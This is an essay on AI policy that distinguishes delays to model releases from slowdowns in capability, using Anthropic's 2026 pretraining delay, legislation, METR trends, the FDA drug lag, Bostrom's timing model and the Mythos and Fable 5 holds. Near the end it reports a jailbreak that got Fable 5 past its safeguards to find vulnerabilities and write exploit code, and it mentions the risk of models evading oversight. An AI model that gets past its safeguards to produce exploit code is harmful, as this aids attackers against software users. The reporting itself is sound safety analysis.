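# Delaying AI Model Releases versus Slowing AI Capability Progress

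## Where a delay can fall between research and public release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them, and each model goes through months of experiments, training and testing before its public release. Some governments and some of these companies now want to slow parts of this process, mostly because they worry that safety work is not keeping up. In 2026 several American companies held back finished models. Anthropic also postponed training a new model.

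News reports call all of these things delays or pauses, which hides a large difference between release delays and capability slowdowns. A *release delay* postpones the date when the public can use a model that already exists. A *capability slowdown* postpones the date when AI at a given level of ability first exists anywhere. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and could start selling it in April. If it waits until July, customers get the model three months late, but the company's own engineers can use it the whole time. If the company instead starts training three months late, even its engineers have no model to use in March. This is a capability slowdown only if no competitor has an equally good model by then, so a capability slowdown, unlike a release delay, depends on the company's rivals too.

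The *capability frontier* is the ability of the most capable AI in existence, released or not. The *internal-public gap* is the difference, in ability or in months, between a developer's best internal model and the best model the public can use. When a company delays a release, the frontier stays where it is and the gap starts to widen. If the company instead trains its next model later, both the internal and public versions arrive later, and the gap may not change.

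### From first experiments to the public

Researchers begin work on a new model by training many small ones to learn which changes to the design, data or training procedure are worth trying at full scale, because full-scale runs are too expensive to use on guesses. A delay at this stage slows the discovery of better methods. A research compute cap, one proposed way to cause such a delay, would limit the computing power a company may use to make AI more capable. The company could still sell its existing models, and its staff could still use them.

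Pretraining is the large training run in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) until it predicts text and other data well. Much of the model's eventual ability comes from this run. Postponing it delays the creation of the model itself, but doesn't stop the small experiments, and the chips set aside for the run can do other work in the meantime, including further training of older models.

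A freshly pretrained network can continue a passage of text but makes a poor assistant. Later training turns it into a product, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. A delay at this stage leaves the company with a model whose abilities it has not fully brought out. The stage also has no clear end. Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during late-stage training, according to company documentation quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026).

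Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, including for AI research, before or without public release. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it in 2023, and a company may never release a model at all. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how in-house versions differ from what customers see. Companies often run "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request, and may let an internal system read and write the company's code or launch training runs. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had reported by then that AI generated roughly 90% of the company's internal code. For these reasons, Kwon and Casper place internal deployment upstream of public release, meaning that a company's private use of its best model helps determine which models the public gets later, and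 when.

A delay in internal deployment keeps the newest model from helping to build its successor. It usually takes the form of a waiting period, a minimum time between finishing a model and using it to help build more capable ones. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A finished model that no employee may use is still part of the capability frontier, which includes every model that exists, so keeping it from researchers can delay only the *next* model.

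Before a general launch, a company may give selected organisations early use of a model, which is called trusted access. For example, security teams may use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. If the company delays only the general launch, these organisations and its own staff can keep using the model while everyone else waits. If it also delays trusted access, only the company has the model, and the selected organisations lose their head start.

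Public release is the last stage. Delaying it keeps the model from customers, from independent researchers who would have studied it, and from people who would have misused it. Experiments, training and internal use can all continue, so a delay at this stage has the smallest direct effect on the development of more capable AI. It may still have an indirect effect, for example through lost revenue. How much of a delay at one stage reappears at a later one (its pass-through) has to be estimated case by case.

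### Four delays in one essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, describes delays at three of these stages. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called for a capability slowdown, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve the capabilities of AI models so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. In the November essay, he describes stopping or pausing AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, and offers a framework for legislation together with steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. The steps are more mixed than the September goal would suggest.

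The delay that drew the most attention concerns pretraining. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage in which Amodei announces it. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (anyone who copies the weights has the model). Amodei adds that no incident prompted the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

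Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which excerpts a TechCrunch report, cites a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale internal research has not stopped and will let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". By Anthropic's own account, the six-week postponement of pretraining will therefore set it back by less than six weeks. However, the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) and into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months. That takes people away from capability research, and the effect could well last beyond January.

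The six weeks are measured against a schedule that only Anthropic knows, so outsiders have to rely on the company's word. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be turning to their later training, as it would have done anyway. This is hard to rule out from outside, but another commenter replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it, so Anthropic has some of its reputation at stake.

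Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story (Eadicicco, 2026), leads with this measure. Anthropic paused releases because it found that its misuse classifiers, programs that screen prompts and responses for signs of misuse, were not yet good enough for more capable models, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause delays only the release of models that already exist, and it ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date.

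The same passage includes a third measure, in which Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. In the lines that Johnson quotes, Amodei does not name the model or say how long the restriction lasted.

Finally, Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment in full and considers the wait absurdly short. Amodei presents it as an experiment and a small first step, and would like the law to require 60 to 90 days from everyone. The commitment covers only capabilities research, so staff could presumably use a new model for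 safety research or security work from the first day. One purpose of the wait is to give researchers time to study the model before it contributes to the next one.

Only the pretraining delay postpones the creation of the model it applies to. The waiting period and restricted internal deployment delay the model that comes afterwards, and the pause on general release delays customers' access. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling in which the estimated delay to the frontier ranges from a few days for the pretraining delay to a few weeks for the waiting period if Anthropic keeps applying it.

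Press reports did not always distinguish a delayed release from delayed training. Johnson reported in CyberScoop, a security news site, that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, which gave its researchers six more weeks to work on safeguards. In the essay, the six weeks apply to pretraining, for a model that does not exist yet. Someone who read only the CyberScoop article would expect a finished product to reach customers in January, but under the essay's timetable the big training run only begins that month. Constantin's article describes the delay correctly, but its headline could leave the same impression. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both correctly place the delay at training.

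### Which stage the existing rules bind

Anthropic took these steps voluntarily. The laws now in force mostly apply to release, though some duties also cover earlier internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the main texts as they stood in January 2026: California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025; New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December; and the European Union's AI Act, together with the Code of Practice that spells out its rules for general-purpose models.

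| Rule | Before or at release | Internal use | Fixed wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A public transparency report for each new frontier model | Risk assessment, with a review before "extensive" internal use; confidential summaries to the state every quarter | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same kind of report | Nearly identical duties; developers must also register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there | None |
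| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A detailed report on the model when it goes on the market | Coverage disputed; under the Code, risk assessment along the whole life of a model | None |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the public report is due only when a model becomes available outside the company. For internal use, large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also review those assessments when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. Kwon and Casper criticize the word "extensively", which neither statute defines, leaving it unclear whether the test is hours of use, number of staff or degree of reliance. The quarterly documents are also only summaries, and neither law gives the state an independent way to check them.

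The periods of days in these statutes are reporting deadlines, and none of them requires a developer to hold back a model. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's registration requirement applies earliest, before development, but it identifies developers to the state without revealing which systems they run internally.

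Europe is harder to place. Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment at all was still an open question in May 2026, according to Pistillo. The argument that it does runs roughly like this. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, and its definition of that phrase includes supply for the provider's "own use". The rules for general-purpose *models* speak only of placing them on the market. But one of the Act's recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and companies usually do this when they connect a model to their internal tools. Against this stand two exclusions, one for systems built solely for scientific research and development, the other for research and testing that precede any market placement or service. Kwon and Casper doubt that either would shelter a company that uses its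 model to speed up commercial AI development. I find that reading persuasive as they set it out, but no

 one had yet tested those boundaries when they wrote. Even on the broad reading, regulators would mostly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes for a model that stays in-house, because the detailed report falls due only on market placement.

At the U.S. federal level, Executive Order 14409 provides for a review of models before release, but participation is voluntary, and the order does not require companies that decline to wait. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in Congress in September 2025, would go further and prohibit the deployment of models whose developers do not comply. However, it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not apply to a system that a company used only for its own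 research.

A developer can therefore finish a model and start using it to build its successor the same day. In California and New York, the developer would have to write risk assessments and file summaries. None of these laws sets a fixed waiting period, but Amodei proposes one of 60 to 90 days that would apply to internal research.

### How much capability fits into a week

Whether six weeks is long depends on how fast the best models improve. The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder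 set of tasks.

If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *d/D* over *d* days. With *D* at about 110 days, the intervals mentioned so far correspond to the following growth factors.

| Interval | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's waiting period) | 0.13 | 1.09 times |
| 6 weeks (the pretraining delay) | 0.38 | 1.3 times |
| 60 days | 0.55 | 1.5 times |
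| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.8 times |
| 6 months (GPT-4's time in-house) | 1.67 | 3.2 times |

Models therefore take roughly six weeks to go from managing 27-hour tasks to managing 35-hour tasks. If a company today used a model internally for six months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its staff would have a model with a time horizon about three times as long as that of the public's model.

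These figures give the progress that normally happens in an interval. They equal the effect of a delay only if the delay sets the frontier back by its full length, and Anthropic expects to recover part of its six weeks. METR's trend also uses the release dates of public models, so if several companies held back launches at once, the measured curve would flatten even though the models inside the companies kept improving at the same rate.

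The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put the six-week factor between about 1.27 and 1.34. The 27-hour horizon is less reliable than the 1.3 factor, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

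Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same gain in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, which made the jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relation is close to a straight line. For models that already handle tasks of many hours, a factor of 1.3 should mean about the same gain each time, provided the line continues into the longer tasks that METR has only begun to use.

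## The case that any delay costs lives

People who oppose slowing AI often measure the harm of delay in lives lost. If a technology will save lives once it arrives, the people it would have saved during each month of delay will die instead. Critics of American drug regulation developed this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI, and writers on AI have borrowed both their reasoning and their figures.

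### The drug lag

Before selling a new drug in the United States, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe since 1938 and that it works since 1962. An FDA official can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Doctors can identify the victims of a harmful drug, and newspapers write about them. People who die while a good drug awaits approval seem to have died just from their disease, and nobody blames the FDA. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, places these people in an "invisible graveyard" and argues that overlooking them biases decisions toward delay.

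*The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reviews several attempts to measure the cost in the 1970s. The FDA approved about 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s but only about 17 a year from 1965. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1974 that the 1962 rules cost consumers $350–450 million and brought them $100 million in benefits. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain and found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs to choose from.

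These studies measured different delays. Wardell and Lasagna looked at existing drugs that reached Americans late, which is much like a release delay for an AI model. Peltzman mostly measured a slowdown in the development of new drugs. His estimate also drew more criticism, because he attributed the whole slowdown to regulation. The number of new drugs began falling some months before the 1962 rules took effect, and it fell similarly in other countries. Drug companies may also have become more cautious on their own after thalidomide, a tranquilizer that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Still, a later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, found that regulation cut the rate of new drug introductions by 60 percent.

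Gieringer measured the harm from delay in deaths instead of dollars. He asked physicians and pharmacologists how much drugs had contributed to the fall in US death rates between 1950 and 1977 from diseases they had helped to control, mainly high blood pressure and stroke. Their answers implied that by the end of the period drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. He then supposed that every drug had arrived a year later. Each year, Americans would have had the previous year's death rate, which was higher by about one twenty-seventh of the total fall due to drugs. In a population of about 200 million, that makes 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, which matches his published range of 37,000 to 76,000 per decade.

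The FDA's approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months by then. Gieringer scaled his figures to those times and estimated 21,000 to 51,000 deaths per decade for an 8-month delay and 51,000 to 120,000 for a 19-month delay. The low ends leave out tuberculosis because the main advance in treating it came before 1950.

The weakest step is assuming that a year's delay in approval postpones all of a drug's benefits by a year. Gieringer concedes that this may overstate the effect. Doctors rarely prescribed drugs for high blood pressure until a public education campaign more than a decade after the first approvals, so approving them earlier might have saved few people. Most of the drugs behind his figures also reached the market before 1962, when approval was still fairly quick. On the other hand, he left out nonfatal illness and the drugs that regulation kept off the market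 entirely.

Caution also saved people. Gieringer estimates that the United States would have had another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties if the FDA had approved thalidomide. He attributes this escape largely to luck, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the drug's effects.

The standard example of a deadly delay is timolol, a heart drug of the class called beta blockers, which the FDA approved in November 1981 for preventing second heart attacks. A study published seven months earlier had shown that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year, so Gieringer counts 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths in those seven months. Wardell had pointed to evidence from as early as 1974, and counting from that year raises the toll more than tenfold, to between 45,000 and 70,000. In a footnote, Gieringer adds that another beta blocker, propranolol, was already on the US market and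 that doctors were free to prescribe it for the same purpose, although they were usually reluctant to prescribe drugs for uses the FDA had not approved.

Such figures can grow when others repeat them. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) credits Gieringer with an estimate in the "hundreds of thousands". He estimated tens of thousands of lives per decade, and his higher figures reach hundreds of thousands only when added up over about two decades. I take from this literature that slow approval killed a substantial number of people, but I don't put much trust in any particular total.

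### From drugs to AI models

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering allowing the release of advanced AI models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the policy newsletter Out of Control, uses the history of beta blockers to argue against this. It argues that a regulator would be blamed for a harmful model but not for the people whom a delayed model would have helped. The essay goes further than critics of drug regulation did, because one general-purpose model can serve hospitals, laboratories and every other industry at once. Delaying its approval could therefore do more harm than delaying a treatment, and could slow progress across the whole economy.

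The essay counts the harm from both later launches and later progress. It assumes that delaying a launch also delays progress, but doesn't estimate how much of the delay carries over. Its examples include reading scans, translating medical records, matching patients to clinical trials and discovering drugs. Existing models can already help with much of this, so if a launch were delayed, patients would mostly lose the new model's improvement over them. The essay also cites the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes from discovery to registration, but that period includes the research itself. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, which sides firmly with the critics, accepts that companies would do much of the clinical testing without the FDA.

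*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* objects to delaying AI capabilities. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and many of them would accept a long delay in AI if it made extinction less likely. The essay argues that only short-term effects can be predicted reliably, so policymakers should be reluctant to impose large, concrete harms on people alive today in return for speculative and very distant benefits. The harm here comes from slower AI development and doesn't depend on when a company launches a particular product.

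Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose earlier work did much to make AI an accepted subject of research on human extinction. His version of the argument includes both kinds of delay but treats them separately, and it is the most mathematically detailed.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers had. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a dangerous operation, or may wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and even reverse aging.

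The analysis is *person-affecting*, meaning that it counts only what happens to people who already exist. Bostrom presents this as one perspective among several and leaves the effect on future generations to other work.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would fall to 33%.

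The next model allows waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date is equivalent to launching as soon as the risk falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. At that point another year of work would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during the year who would otherwise have survived the launch. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best waiting times for many combinations, including these:

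| Risk removed per year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting gains nothing if safety work makes no progress, and a long wait is unnecessary if that progress is very fast. The longest waits make sense when safety work advances at a moderate pace, and mostly when the initial risk is high.

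Bostrom then adds three refinements. People may care less about distant years, life after superintelligence may be twice as good, and a person's thousandth year may matter less than their fiftieth. With all three, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait is 1.1 years and the risk at launch is 18%. If the risk starts at 50%, the optimal wait is 8.4 years and the risk at launch is still 21%. Few people would want their government to accept a one-in-five chance of extinction. Because the arithmetic is sound, anyone who rejects that result has to reject one of the premises.

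In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch. Bostrom also presents a model that splits the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he leaves loosely defined) is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. Safety researchers have only weaker systems to study until Phase 2, when they can test the AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He therefore assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of Phase 2, at 25% a year for the next 12 months, and more slowly after that.

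Suppose AGI is five years away, safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. If nobody can change the date of AGI, the best pause is 3.6 months. If a planner can also speed up development, the best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80%, it is better not to speed up and to pause for three years. Bostrom describes the general pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI is developed quickly and a pause follows.

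This advice depends on the assumed rates. At 70% a year, 3.6 months of work removes about 30% of the risk, which would take almost three and a half years at the Phase 1 rate. Nobody has measured either rate for a system of this kind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a different model of AI development, in which a month's pause helps more early than late. A month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the risk of catastrophe added up over time) by 0.117, or by 0.255 if researchers move their computing power into safety work. The benefit shrinks the later the pause comes and turns negative after about 16 months, because existing AI is dangerous by then and pausing leaves people exposed to it. The paper cites Bostrom for the possible exception that stronger models may make safety research productive enough for a later pause to help more than an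 early one. The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about how much more safety researchers learn from a more capable system, and how dangerous it is to have one around while they study it.

In the previous section's terms, a longer Phase 1 is a capability slowdown. The Phase 2 pause resembles a release delay but also covers scaling, since Bostrom would place it before "maximum scaleup or general deployment". A company that delayed its launch but kept training stronger models for its own use would not be following his advice.

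Bostrom also considers safety tests. With them, the best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, rather than on a fixed date. Anthropic's pause on general releases works this way, but its 14-day waiting period does not. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

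### Objections to the surgery comparison

Surgery requires the patient's consent, and Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions it, although launching superintelligence would be an operation on everyone at once. Häggström does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies that the patient presumably makes the final decision and that an analysis of the risks can inform it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show who could consent to a launch, and nobody has a procedure for asking.

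In the same discussion, a commenter (Jan Kulveit, according to a later participant) objects that people want more than extra years of healthy life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but replies that concern for one's children favors a later launch, while concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, though it would probably change his results more than the other preferences would.

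One commenter objects to counting only people now alive, arguing that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answers that he does not endorse this person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that governments in practice pay far more attention to current citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. Another participant supports him by citing a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a plain question about human extinction did not rate it as uniquely bad. But giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none. If they have substantial weight, a failed launch is far worse than the loss of everyone now alive, while the harm from waiting a few years hardly changes. As Bostrom notes, his 2003 paper showed that giving future people such weight can justify even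 very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction.

Kulveit also predicts in the comment that people will quote the paper as a case for acceleration in general, whatever its caveats. Clark (2026) gives that worry some support in *Import AI 445* by summarizing the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although the next line mentions pausing near the end.

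Other commenters question the list of possible outcomes. A failed launch might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, and the model doesn't include this. Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough would justify longer waits. In his example with AGI five years away and an initial risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.1 years if death rates fall sharply before launch. He does not estimate how likely that is, which is a significant omission because the best pause depends on it.

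Even if these objections are right, people will die because superintelligence came late if it would cure most diseases. A case for delay therefore has to show that the added safety is worth those lives.

### What people use while they wait

Delaying an AI model differs from delaying a drug because users still have the previous model, whereas a patient who cannot get a new drug may have no treatment at all. People therefore lose only the difference between what they could do with the two models during the delay. On METR's trend, described in the previous section, a six-week delay leaves the public with a model whose time horizon is about three-quarters as long as the new one's.

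Drug patients sometimes have substitutes too, such as propranolol, which doctors could have prescribed. Marginal Revolution credits the economist Casey Mulligan with the point that people who cannot get a vaccine may turn to untested remedies that are unsafe or useless. AI users could similarly respond to a delay by switching to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. In many cases, though, the substitute is the same company's previous model, which millions of people have already used.

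Defenders of the invisible-graveyard argument can reply that some benefits need the new capability. If the new model can design a certain drug and the old one can't, the patients who need that drug are in the same position as those who waited for timolol. Bostrom's argument is an extreme case, since no existing model can reverse aging. This is a good reply, but it applies to fewer benefits than the long lists in essays on AI suggest, and a capable model is only the first step toward a cure. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments still have to go through clinical trials and reach patients around the world.

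The effect of a delay also depends on who needs the new capability. During a release delay, a pharmaceutical laboratory with trusted access could use the new model to search for drugs, while a clinic that wanted it for reading scans would have to keep using the old one. If the company postpones the training run instead, the laboratory has to wait too.

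## The case for holding models back before release

A release gate keeps a finished model from the public until the developer or a regulator considers it safe enough. People who favor gates can accept that delay leads to deaths. They argue that a short delay prevents the most harm when it comes just before release, mainly because it limits misuse. A criminal who wants to plan a cyberattack with an AI model must be able to send it prompts, and before release only the developer's staff and a few chosen testers can.

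In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. He argues that if Anthropic had let anyone with a credit card use it, attackers would have gained previously unknown ways into essentially all software, including every major operating system.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that a hold can give defenders a head start. The abilities that help an attacker find a flaw also help the software's owner find and repair it, so whoever gets the model first has an advantage. The head start is temporary, since Anthropic expected in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A hold therefore helps only if defenders finish much of the repair work before then.

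Another argument for holding a model back is that the delay does little harm. Development continues in the meantime, and customers still have the previous model. If every launch waited three weeks, the public would always be three weeks behind, but the gap would not grow with each new model. OpenAI came close to this argument in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), where it accepted a hold as a "short-term step". It also listed the people who go without the new model during a hold, including businesses, software developers and the cyber defenders whom the hold is meant to help. Because development continues, a hold also does little for anyone worried about the pace of development.

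### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a law requiring frontier models to be tested by a qualified third party before release. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. He based the proposal on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airplanes. Anthropic had supported disclosure laws such as SB 53 while it was unclear what form the risks would take, but Amodei thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability had made this clear and that binding rules should follow.

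Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The tests concern four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would examine that developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, then publish a review.

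The framework is more cautious than the essay about blocking a release. It offers lawmakers several options and suggests that they could begin with a lighter one. In the option it describes most fully, a government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
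- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To guard against abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to sue for each remedy rather than act on its own judgment of the risk. Under these terms, a developer in good standing could launch a new model without asking anyone first. Aircraft makers cannot do that, so the comparison with aviation fits the essay better than it fits the framework.

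Even so, the proposal goes further than OpenAI's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts it with a plan OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the outside evaluator cannot block deployment. Both plans rely on evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly address this criticism by exempting small companies. A fast-growing company would come under the rules just as it became a serious rival, though by then it could probably afford to comply.

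A more basic difficulty is that two of the four risks, an AI system escaping its developer's control and an AI system automating research, can arise without public release. The framework handles internal use through disclosure, requiring a developer's risk reports to cover any in-house model that is substantially riskier than the ones it sells. The developer would not need approval to train such a model or use it internally.

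### Three holds in 2026

No such law existed in 2026, but three holds that year show how release gates can work in practice. Anthropic imposed one on itself, the US government ordered another, and OpenAI agreed to a third at the government's request.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic then withdrew the models from all customers | OpenAI, at the government's request |
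| Start | 7 April, with a limited release | 12 June, three days after launch | 26 June, with a limited preview |
| Who kept access | Anthropic and about 50 partners, with about 150 more invited in June | No customers at first; the order did not cover Anthropic's American staff | OpenAI and a small group of approved partners |
| Wider access | 9 June (9 weeks), through Fable 5, a newer model with safeguards | 1 July (19 days) | 9 July (13 days) |
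| Training and internal use | Both continued | Foreign staff lost access; Anthropic announced no pause in training | OpenAI announced no pause in either |

Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the limited release. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and many had already been working with the model for several weeks. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, but set no fixed date. In the meantime it released two less capable models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The public got its first Mythos-class model 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

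That model was Fable 5, launched on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests and many harmless ones. Only a small number of trusted partners received Mythos 5.

Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

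The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried other models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It still wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

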